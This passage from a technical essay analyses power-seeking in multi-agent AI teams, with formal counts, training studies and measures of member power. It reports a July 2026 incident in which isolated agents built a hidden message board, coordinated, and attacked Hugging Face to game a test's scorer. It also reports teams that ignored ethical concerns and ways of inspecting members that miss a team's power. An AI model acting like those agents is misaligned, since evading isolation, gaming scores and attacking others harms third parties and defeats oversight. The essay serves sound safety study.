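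However, the inequality allows the two values to be equal, so a channel doesn't always help. In the jamming lock with utilities 0 to 4, a channel raises the team's value in 96 of the 120 cases. In the other 24, the team's best outcome is to halt, which doesn't require the code.

The argument also assumes that the agents share one reward. With separate rewards, an agent may do worse once others can learn what it knows, like a card player whose opponents can see their hand. The reward must also not depend on the channel itself. If some utility functions penalize an open channel directly, the team may prefer to keep it closed.

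### When the channel has a price

If opening the channel costs $c$, the team should open it when

$$V^*_{\text{open}}(u) - V^*_{\text{closed}}(u) > c$$

If communication reduces the team's reward only when an agent sends a message, $c$ is the expected total penalty for the messages in the team's best plan. This total depends on how penalties are assigned. Goldman and Zilberstein mention arrangements in which each sender incurs a penalty for its own message, others in which the agents exchange messages jointly and incur a single penalty, and protocols that add a penalty for acknowledgements.

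With utilities 0 to 4, opening a channel that carries the whole code is worthwhile in the following numbers of cases.

| Price | Jamming lock | Locked stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The row for a price of 0 counts only teams that strictly gain from the channel. In the jamming lock, all 96 of those teams use the channel to run. In the locked stop, all 48 use it to stop, and the 24 that would still open it at a price of 0.5 all want to halt safely. A team's attempt to open a channel therefore doesn't show whether the team wants to keep its options open or give them up.

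The channel is less valuable in the locked stop because a team that can't stop reliably can still reach any target. With the utilities 0 to 4, the team never loses more than 1 by lacking the code. In the jamming lock, the loss can be as large as 3, when a target is worth 4, halting is worth 1 and jamming is worth 0.

A designer could try to keep a channel closed by penalizing the team for opening it. In the jamming lock, a penalty of 3.5 is enough for every case in the table. But if all the utilities were ten times larger, the gains would be too, and the same penalty would deter far fewer teams. The penalty has to exceed the information's value to the team, which the designer may not know.

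### The July 2026 agent incident

These calculations treat the lack of a communication channel as a fact about the environment. But in July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board over about five days, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. The agents divided up work and reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

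The agents had communicated before. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, which summarizes the company's own report, dates the first message board to May. OpenAI's response to a security incident on July 5 cleared that board, although the responders didn't know it existed. By July 8, the agents had set up another.

In the terms of the model, OpenAI had intended an environment in which no agent's actions affected what another observed. The actual environment allowed such effects, and the agents found them. A feasible set worked out from the intended environment would have left out plans that the agents could carry out. Likewise, the counts for a lock without a channel are valid only if agent 1 has no way to pass on the code.

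The incident doesn't confirm the power-seeking theorem for teams, however, because the theorem assumes a single shared reward. These agents had many different tasks, and nobody had given them a common reward. Many of the tasks were impossible, so the agents assigned to them had a similar aim, to get a passing score anyway. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which resembles teamwork but can't be derived from a team reward. The web edition of Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes participation in the attack partly to a general inclination to help "peers". OpenAI likewise listed "agents adopting goals from one another" among the patterns behind the incident.

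The agents' behaviour wasn't optimal either. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the attack was unnecessary even for agents that wanted only a passing score.

The theorem compares one reward function with all its permutations, and the incident also doesn't provide that comparison. The agents that never joined the message board can't serve as a comparison group, because those that found it had usually received impossible tasks. The incident is consistent with a channel being useful for many different goals, but it can't show what share of goals would lead agents to seek one.

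The evidence has limits too. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and restricted its scope to a single week. METR acknowledges that its data omit a small fraction of the agents' communication and that it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts. These problems cast more doubt on the conclusions about the agents' motives than on the finding that the agents communicated, because the investigators had a copy of the messages.

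## Teams that fall short of the best joint policy

The counts for the three locks assume that the team finds its best joint policy. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every Dec-POMDP, which suggests a general argument that real teams don't seek power:

1. The best joint policy is infeasible to compute.
2. Real teams therefore don't follow it.
3. Only optimal policies show the power-seeking tendency.
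4. Real teams therefore don't show it.

Computing the best joint policy is infeasible for some teams but not all, so anyone who argues that a team falls short of it for this reason has to show that the team's problem is hard.

A team may find a good joint policy rather than the best one, but a good policy often takes the same branch as the best. In the two-bit example, agent 1 halts or runs, and running lets each agent set one bit. The utilities 0 to 4 can be assigned to the five possible outcomes in 120 ways. A team that always gets within 1.5 of its optimum must run in 72 of these cases, because halting would give it at least 2 less than the optimum. In the other 48 cases, it could halt or run.

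### Teams that miss an easy optimum

Real teams often miss their best joint policy, for reasons that may have nothing to do with hardness. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave teams of ten language-model agents a problem with an obvious solution. The agents start with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. Requests and replies are free, and a public directory lists who holds what. Every agent is instructed to maximize the group's revenue, so the agents only have to ask for what they lack, send what others ask for and submit finished tasks. A scripted team that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

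Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents reached 79% of that figure, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%. Yadav and colleagues then automated either the requests for information or the replies. The o3 team reached 95% with automatic replies but 15% with automatic requests, so its main problem was that agents didn't send information when others asked for it.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the result shows that a team can fall far short of a policy that takes no computation to find. How close a team gets to its optimum has to be measured, because it can't be derived from complexity theory.

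### Choosers that settle for less than the best

The claim that only optimal policies show the tendency is false. Turner and Tadepalli prove that several other ways of choosing among outcome lotteries show it too:

- A satisficer picks at random among the lotteries whose expected utility reaches some threshold.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent picks lottery $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{(u\cdot x)/T}$, so better lotteries are likelier, and a higher temperature $T$ makes the choice more random.
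- A best-of-$k$ chooser draws $k$ lotteries at random and takes the best.
- A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction of lotteries.

Even an agent that minimizes expected utility has the power-seeking tendency, since minimizing $u$ is the same as maximizing $-u$. The conditions and the $n$-to-1 majority are the same as for an optimizer, except that the count is based on which branch is more likely to be chosen rather than which is best.

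These agents all choose among lotteries, but a team might choose among joint policies instead. In the two-bit example, four of the eight joint policies halt, but only one of the five lotteries does. The table gives the number of cases, out of 120, in which running is more likely than halting and the number in which halting is more likely. In any remaining cases, the two are equally likely.

| How the team chooses | Among lotteries: run, halt | Among joint policies: run, halt |
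|---|---|---|
| The best | 96, 24 | 96, 24 |
| Boltzmann with $T = 1$ | 96, 24 | 72, 48 |
| At random among those worth at least 3 | 72, 0 | 72, 48 |
| The best of two random draws | 120, 0 | 48, 48 |
| The best of six random draws | 96, 24 | 96, 24 |

When the team takes the better of two random joint policies, the majority for running disappears, because half of the joint policies halt. The team needs at least six draws to restore the 4-to-1 majority. With that many draws, it is more likely than not to draw the best string, so halting is the more likely choice only if it is the best outcome.

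The duplicates favour halting in this example. If only one joint policy led to halting and many led to each string, the duplicates would favour running. So a team that chooses imperfectly among joint policies may have a weaker or stronger tendency than the theorem for lotteries suggests.

Training adjusts an initial set of local policies in response to reward, without comparing all the lotteries or all the joint policies, so it fits neither column. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem can still apply to a training procedure, but only if permuting the reward moves the trained policies from one branch to the other, which has to be checked for each team.

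### A learner too weak to be retargeted

It sometimes fails, and Turner and Tadepalli give an example that supports the argument from hardness. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must get past deadly traps to collect keys, swords, torches and amulets. Suppose the reward assigns a value to each kind of item and adds up the values of the items the player holds at the end. Permuting the four values produces the other rewards in the orbit.

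DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't learn to leave the first room under any of these rewards. It explores too little to get out, and a reward it never encounters can't influence what it learns. No permutation can make it leave, so it isn't retargetable from staying to leaving, even though the rooms beyond the first contain far more possible outcomes.

Suppose a better learner can explore the next three rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it stays in the first room for the key, the key must be worth more to it than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that can explore much more of the game, to be even more retargetable. They speculate that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, because learning algorithms are often impressive for how many different tasks they can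 learn.

A team could fail to learn, as DQN did on Montezuma's Revenge. If using the running branch takes coordination that the members never learn during training, they may halt whatever the reward. This part of the argument from hardness holds up, but it depends on the learning algorithm as much as on the problem. Montezuma's Revenge was as hard in 2021 as in 2015, but by then better algorithms could learn it. The argument also depends on which behaviour is hard to learn. A team that never learns to shut down together will keep running under every reward, even those that make halting best.

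### Changes that several members must make together

A learning procedure that stops when no member can improve the team's result by changing policy alone may miss a whole branch if several members have to change at once to enter it. This failure has no counterpart for a single agent.

Suppose two agents each choose to continue or halt. The team reaches the best of three targets if both continue, halts if both halt, and stalls if only one continues. The five possible outcomes (the three targets, halting and stalling) again have the utilities 0 to 4. A learning procedure changes one agent's choice at a time, whenever that raises the reward, and stops when no single change would raise it. The following counts, like those for the locks, are new.

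| | Both continue | Both halt | The team stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team optimum | 72 | 24 | 24 |
| Result of learning if both start by halting | 36 | 60 | 24 |
| Result of learning if both start by continuing | 90 | 6 | 24 |

At the team optimum, continuing is more common than halting by 3 to 1. If both agents start by halting, learning makes halting the more common outcome. For example, suppose the best target is worth 4, halting is worth 2 and stalling is worth 0. Either agent would lower the reward by continuing alone, so both keep halting.

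If the agents start by continuing, the majority grows to 15 to 1. For example, when halting is worth 4, the best target 3 and stalling 0, both agents should halt, but if only one does, the team stalls. The trap therefore keeps the team doing whatever it did at the start. This would help a designer who wants a halted team to stay halted but hinder one who wants to train a running team to stop.

Agents that learn at the same time can get stuck in the same way. In the earlier halt-or-continue table, the reward is 10 if both continue, 6 if both halt and 0 otherwise. Suppose each agent initially continues with probability 0.1, independently of the other. An agent then averages $0.1 \cdot 10 = 1$ when it continues and $0.9 \cdot 6 = 5.4$ when it halts, so both learn to continue even less often. A single controller that chose for both would compare 10 with 6 and have both continue.

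Independent exploration also makes the best option hard to find. If two agents each continue one time in ten, both continue in 1% of runs. If ten agents had to continue together, all ten would do so about once in ten billion runs. The team would be in much the same position as DQN in the first room, even though each member could easily carry out its own part.

### What centralized training can fix

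The usual remedy for the members' separate views is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use the state, every member's observations and any other available information. After training, each member acts on its own history alone. Many such methods have a central critic, a learned estimate of the team's expected return. If a run's return is higher than the critic's estimate, training makes each member more likely to repeat its actions.

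A critic with more information can judge a run more accurately, and each member's own estimate no longer has to account for observations that member never saw. But this doesn't remove the trap. If the other agent nearly always halts, continuing alone is worse than halting, and an accurate critic will rate it lower. The critic could help if it learned the value of both agents continuing, but for that the agents would have to try it together. Li and colleagues point out that earlier methods, even those with a central critic, assume that the agents explore independently.

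Li and colleagues' own method, AgentMixer, lets the agents' actions depend on one another during training, so two agents can try continuing in the same run. They prove that the method converges to an approximate correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, no member can do better by changing only its own response to the action assigned to it. Both agents halting meets this condition in the halt-or-continue table, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the team will learn to continue, though coordinated exploration may make that easier in practice.

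### Language-model teams trained on a shared reward

Researchers have recently applied the same framework to language models. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is its complete response, the horizon is the maximum number of turns, and all the agents share one reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies MAGRPO, a method from August 2025, as the earliest systematic version among the works it covers. MAGRPO samples a group of responses and updates each agent based on how the team's return compares with a baseline computed from that group.

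None of the experiments on language-model teams discussed here, including Yadav and colleagues', measured POWER or retargetability. Testing retargetability would require training the same team repeatedly in the same environment, permuting the values of the outcomes each time, and recording which branch each trained team chose. The studies of training instead keep each task's reward fixed and measure whether training makes the team better at earning it.

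A team often falls short of the best joint policy. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) trained pairs of agents on six tasks: two set in Minecraft, two that involve gathering information from different sources, and two that involve software tools. The agents share a reward and a central critic during training but act on their own information afterwards. Each agent also has a summary of the situation, which is trained to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action.

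| Task | One trained agent | Team with a standard critic | Team with Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Gathering | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Bridge Building | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Cross-Lingual Gathering | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Multi-Source Gathering | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Stateful Tool | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Filesystem Wrangling | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

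The figures are success rates, except in the two gathering tasks that use text sources, where they measure how well the answer matches the correct one. In Bridge Building, two agents start on opposite sides of a gap and must connect their halves while avoiding hazards visible only from certain positions. Without training, the model never succeeded at either Minecraft task, and prompting several copies to work together didn't help. Training on a shared reward can therefore produce coordinated behaviour that the untrained model doesn't show.

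Filesystem Wrangling resembles the lock with a channel. One agent can read files but not change them, and the other can change files but not read them, so the first has to send the second file paths a turn in advance. A single agent with both abilities beat the team trained with the standard critic, as one would expect if separating information hurts performance. But it lost to the team trained with Chen and colleagues' method. If the single agent had as many actions per turn as the team, it fell short of its own optimum, which must be at least as high as the team's.

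These experiments are small, with only three test maps for Bridge Building and two members in every team. Chen and colleagues also don't give upper bounds on what each team could achieve, so the success rates don't show how far the joint policies are from the best ones.

Papers on other methods also report large gains. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), multi-agent training raised accuracy on planning tasks from a single-agent baseline of 14% to 47% to between 96.0% and 99.5%. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) also trains a team as a Dec-POMDP with a joint reward, and reports that the team's code passed 74.6% of tests. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), only an annotator has access to the shared reward, so the team has to learn it from the annotator's preferences.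 Retargeting such a team would require changing those preferences.

### When one agent does better than several

Most language-model teams in use consist of models that nobody trained to work together. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues measured when such teams help. They compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from three families. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and varied how the agents were organized. The baseline was a single agent. In the four kinds of team, the agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, talked directly to one another, or combined a coordinator with direct contact.

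The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis. Teams whose members talked directly to one another did 9.2% better on web browsing. On a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, not percentage points. By the preprint's measure, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose coordinator checked their work.

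Additional agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. In the published paper, such a threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of validation configurations on two benchmarks of software and terminal tasks. Kim and colleagues present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing between a team and a single agent, not a universal law. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

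These comparisons support the claim that real teams fall short only indirectly, because they compare a team with a single agent, not with the team's best joint policy. The team also has to divide a fixed computing budget among its members, so it might do worse than the single agent even if its members coordinated as well as possible. And a team that does badly can still choose the branch with more options, as in the jamming lock when one target is worth 40.

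### Effective teams that drop ethical constraints

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of well-behaved models behave at least as well as the models do alone, as one would expect if poor coordination made teams harmless. They used 12 tasks where a business goal conflicted with ethics. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which developed the main models in the study.

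In ten of the tasks, a consultancy has to write a business proposal. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on US enforcement actions, such as a case of discriminatory lending. In the team version, agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst email one another and produce a joint proposal. Language models score the proposal for business value and for adherence to the principles Anthropic uses in training its models. The paper calls the second score the ethics score.

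The other two tasks are to write programs. One recommends news articles, some of which contain misinformation that attracts more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. For these tasks, the researchers measured the results by running the code.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents on average. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

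| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. But refusals account for only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores with Opus 4.1. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

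The transcripts suggest that the teams' coordination failures were part of the problem. Agents with narrow assignments ignored constraints that nobody had written into their part of the task. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and later left those agents out of the conversation. In one run of the news task, an agent that had built a fairly balanced recommender approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation without mentioning the conflict. Poor communication made these teams less likely to follow the models' ethical guidelines, but they still did well on the business goal.

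This doesn't show that the teams sought power. A proposal can get a low ethics score for recommending unfair loans, for instance, without keeping any more options open. Shen and colleagues also found a similarly large gap with Claude Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams were less effective than single agents, partly because the agents often got the format of their emails wrong.

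## Power of the team and power of its members

A team's power is what its members can bring about together. One member's power is what it can bring about alone while the others keep their policies fixed. Either can grow without the other, and the power-seeking theorem for teams concerns only the team's power.

To compare them, hold the other members' policies $\pi_{-i}$ fixed and let member $i$ choose any local policy. It can then produce the outcome lotteries

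$$\mathcal{C}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \{x^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})} : \pi_i \text{ is a local policy of member } i\},$$

all of which belong to the team's feasible set $\mathcal{C}$. Averaging the best value over a distribution of utility functions $u$ gives a number for each kind of power:

$$P_{\text{team}} = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} u\cdot x\Big], \qquad P_i(\pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}_i(\pi_{-i})} u\cdot x\Big]$$

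A member's power can't exceed the team's, because the member chooses from a smaller set. The measure of a member's power also assumes that the others don't adapt to $u$, so it describes a member whose goal has changed without the rest of the team responding.

In the lock, agent 1 can only wait after it has run, so the only lottery it can reach is the one agent 2's entry produces. Agent 2 can still choose among 30 entries, so it has all the team's remaining power.

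### POWER in a game with several players

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 project supervised by Alex Turner, extends the single-agent measure to Bayesian games. In such a game, each player has a type, which determines its reward function. All players know the joint distribution of types, but each learns only its own. They then act once, at the same time. A strategy $\sigma_i$ maps player $i$'s type to an action, possibly a random one, and the player's POWER is

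$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(t_i,a_i,a_{-i}) \mid t_i,\sigma_{-i}\big]\Big]$$

POWER measures the best the player could do against the others' strategies, however badly it is playing now, so the player's own strategy doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

An agent's POWER therefore depends on how the others play. In the earlier halt-or-continue table, the reward is 10 if both agents continue, 6 if both halt and 0 otherwise. If agent 2 wants to help, it continues, and agent 1's POWER is 10. If agent 2 wants to do as much harm as possible, it continues with probability 3/8, and agent 1's expected reward is 3.75 whatever it does. If the agents play a Nash equilibrium, agent 1's POWER is 10, 6 or 3.75, depending on which one they play.

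Stavrianos proves a theorem for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number $c$ for every combination of types and actions. For any strategies $\sigma$,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i(\sigma) \ \ge\ c,$$

with equality exactly when $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. Each player's best response earns at least as much as its current strategy, and the rewards from the current strategies add up to $c$. The two sides are equal only if nobody can improve.

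Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, player 1 already wins and player 2 could win by switching, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 0, and the total is 0.

Total POWER is thus higher when the players play badly. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the LessWrong version of the post, considered this a problem for the definition. Turner replied that it reflects something real, since better play leaves opponents fewer mistakes to exploit. The post also suggests a wider principle of "power-scarcity", that one player usually gains POWER at another's expense, but this is a conjecture beyond constant-sum games.

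A team with a shared reward is at the opposite extreme. Stavrianos suspects that such a team's total POWER equals the total its members would have if everyone helped them. The halt-or-continue table shows that this can't hold for every equilibrium. If both agents halt, each has a POWER of 6, although each would have 10 with a helpful partner. The two totals are equal at the team optimum.

The definition also gives every member of such a team the same POWER, provided that all of them know the shared utility function and play a member-by-member optimum for it. No member can then raise the team's return by changing only its own policy, so each member's POWER is the team's average return, which equals $P_{\text{team}}$ at the team optimum. A member that can only wait has as much POWER as one that makes every decision, because both benefit equally from the team's return.

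So in a team that shares its reward, one can't tell from this POWER who is in control. That requires either $P_i$, with the others' policies held fixed, or a direct measure of a member's influence. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an informal companion post, defines a direct measure of a player's effect on some numerical outcome.

### Two agents in a gridworld

If the agents move repeatedly, there may be many equilibria, each with its own values of POWER. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid picking one by fixing the order in which the agents learn. Agent H, representing a human, first learns the best policy for its reward function without a trained partner. They then freeze that policy and let agent A, representing a powerful AI, learn the best response to it. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and, for each state, average each agent's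 value over those pairs.

The first experiments in the series used a grid of nine cells, so the two agents had 81 possible pairs of positions. Each pair was a state with a random reward between 0 and 1. The agents received identical reward functions with some probability and independent ones otherwise, so that probability was also the correlation between their rewards. The experimenters then measured how closely the agents' POWER agreed across the 81 states.

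| Correlation between rewards | Correlation between POWER |
|---|---|
| 0 | About −0.5 |
| About 0.2 | About 0 |
| 1 | 1 |

Agents with unrelated goals tended to value different states highly. Agent H had less POWER when agent A stood in the centre, where it had more moves available, even though the agents could pass through each other. On average, this conflict disappeared only when the agents' goals were somewhat similar.

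Harris and simonsdsuo next placed agents with independent goals in a 31-cell maze and varied how much the agents cared about the future and whether they could occupy the same cell. The correlations between the agents' POWER were as follows.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to overlap reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both then had less POWER next to each other and so shared an interest in keeping apart. The same rule increased the conflict between far-sighted agents, because agent A had the most POWER where it could trap agent H in a dead-end corridor, and agent H had unusually little POWER there.

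These numbers come from two small grids in which agent H never adapts to agent A. The correlations might be different if both agents learned equally fast. Both agents also see the whole state, so the experiments don't cover teams whose members have private observations.

The last row of the first table applies to a team with a shared reward. Its result needs no experiment, because two agents that always receive the same reward at the same time have the same value in every state, whatever their policies. The experiment shows where that value comes from. Agent H had slightly more POWER in a corner with agent A in the centre (0.921) than with their positions reversed (0.914), so the freedom of movement of agent A, the more adaptable partner, was worth more to agent H than its own.

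### A penalty on members' power over one another

Even in a team with a shared reward, a member may malfunction, come under an attacker's control or acquire a different goal. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to limit the damage a teammate could do. In their assembly-line example, specialization speeds up production, but any one worker can halt it.

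Let $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ be agent $i$'s expected return if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and follow $\pi$ afterwards. Agent $j$'s power over agent $i$ is the difference between what $i$ expects now and what it would expect if $j$ took the worst possible action for one step:

$$\text{power}_{j \to i}(s,\pi) = Q_i^\pi\big(s,\pi(s)\big) - \min_{a_j} Q_i^\pi\big(s,(a_j,\pi_{-j}(s))\big)$$

With a shared reward, a member has the same power over every teammate, because the loss is the same for all. If all of $j$'s actions are equally bad for $i$, then $j$ has no power over $i$. This kind of power differs from $P_i$, which depends on how many outcomes a member can reach. A member that can choose among ten equally valuable targets may have a high $P_i$ but no power in Li and Dennis's sense.

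Each agent then maximizes its usual return minus $\lambda$ times the power its teammates have over it, added up over the run. With several teammates, Li and Dennis average the teammates' powers. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much reward an agent will give up for safety. In one of their games, action X is worth 3 but lets the other player reduce that reward to 0, while action Y guarantees 2. An agent prefers Y if $3 - 3\lambda < 2$, which means $\lambda > 1/3$.

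The penalty has to apply in every state, including states the team never expects to reach. If it applied only at the start, the agents would stop guarding against a teammate as soon as it misbehaved. Li and Dennis prove that an equilibrium with this penalty exists in every finite game where the agents see the state.

Such agents can be trained in two ways. The sampling method replaces a teammate's action with a harmful one with probability $\lambda$ at each step. The direct method subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step, which requires a simulator that can go back and try a different action.

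The main test is a cooking game with two agents and one shared reward. One agent can fetch only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup must contain three of the same ingredient. The agents share a nearby pot, and each also has a private pot further away. They make nine soups if one uses the shared pot and the other its private pot, but only eight if both use their private pots. The faster plan gives one agent the chance to ruin the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient.

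The following figures are averages over five training runs with $\lambda = 0.25$.

| Training | Task reward | Power over the first agent | Power over the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| Sampling method | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| Direct method | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

The direct method gives up 10% of the reward and reduces each agent's exposure by about 60%.

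In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Here $\lambda = 0.0001$.

| Training | Task reward | Power over the first agent | Power over the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Sampling method | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Direct method | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

A team trained only on the task earns a good reward but remains one wrong action away from disaster. The sampling method doesn't help, probably because the agents almost never see a failure in training. If the probability of failure is 0.0001 per step, only about 1% of 105-step runs contain one. The direct method again reduces the reward by 10% but removes nearly all the danger.

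The power figures measure robustness by calculating, for each step, how much a harmful action would reduce the team's reward. They don't show how the teams would cope with a member that misbehaved for more than one step, which Li and Dennis leave to future work. Their agents also see the full state. In a Dec-POMDP, a member may not notice that a teammate has failed, so one bad action could do more damage.

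### More options for the team, but not for any member

Limiting each member's power doesn't limit the team's. Suppose three members vote on whether to halt or run, and the majority decides. If the team runs, they vote again between targets A and B, so the final state is halted, A or B. Members learn whether the team is running but don't see one another's votes.

By the same counting as before, at least twice as many shared utility functions favour running as favour halting, because running leaves two outcomes available. Suppose A is the best outcome, and the plan is for everyone to vote to run and then to vote for A. If one member changes its votes, the others outvote it both times and the team still reaches A. If the plan were for everyone to vote to halt, one member couldn't prevent the halt either. Under either plan, each member acting alone can reach exactly one outcome.

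If the utilities of the three outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the two kinds of power are as follows.

| Situation | Team's power | Power of one member alone |
|---|---|---|
| The team has halted | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The team is running, and all plan to vote for A | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Running increases the team's power but doesn't change any member's power. Any two members acting together could still redirect the team to B, but no member could do so alone.

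Which members have power also depends on details of the plan that don't affect the reward. If members 1 and 2 vote for A and member 3 votes for B, the team reaches A, but either member 1 or member 2 alone could switch the result to B. Li and Dennis' penalty would favour the plan where all three vote for A, which is equally good and gives nobody this power, but it would not make the team halt.

### More control for one member, but no new options for the team

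Suppose a running team can let member 1 choose the target instead of voting on it. The team can still reach A or B, so its power remains 0.67. Member 1's power rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and each other member's stays at 0.50.

The power-seeking theorem makes no prediction about this change. For every shared utility function, the best value is the same with or without the vote, so the team has no reason either to give member 1 control or to refuse it. If voting took time and reduced the reward even slightly, every team that wanted to run would prefer to let member 1 decide.

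Separate observations can provide a stronger reason to give one member control. If only member 1 can see which target is safe and it cannot communicate with the others, a vote wastes its information. Giving it control would then let the team achieve more, but would also make the team dependent on it. This does no harm while member 1 shares the team's goal. If its goal changes, it can take the team to the worse target, whereas under the unanimous plan it would lose the vote.

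### What inspecting single members can miss

If an inspector checked each member of the voting team in turn, holding the others' policies fixed, they would find that no member could change the result with its vote. Retraining one member to vote for halting wouldn't stop the team either, because the redundancy that lets the team tolerate one faulty member also lets it outvote one corrected member.

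Testing groups of members would reveal the team's power, but a team of 20 has 1,048,575 possible groups, counting single members and the whole team. It may be easier to change every member's objective at once and see which outcomes the team then reaches.

Checking each member's values has a similar weakness, because some models Shen and colleagues tested scored lower on ethics when working in teams than when working alone. In a blog post on that study, Anthropic notes that most AI safety research has studied single agents.

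Testing only the whole team would also miss shifts of power between its members. The voting team can reach the same targets before and after it hands control to member 1, so the test would show no change.
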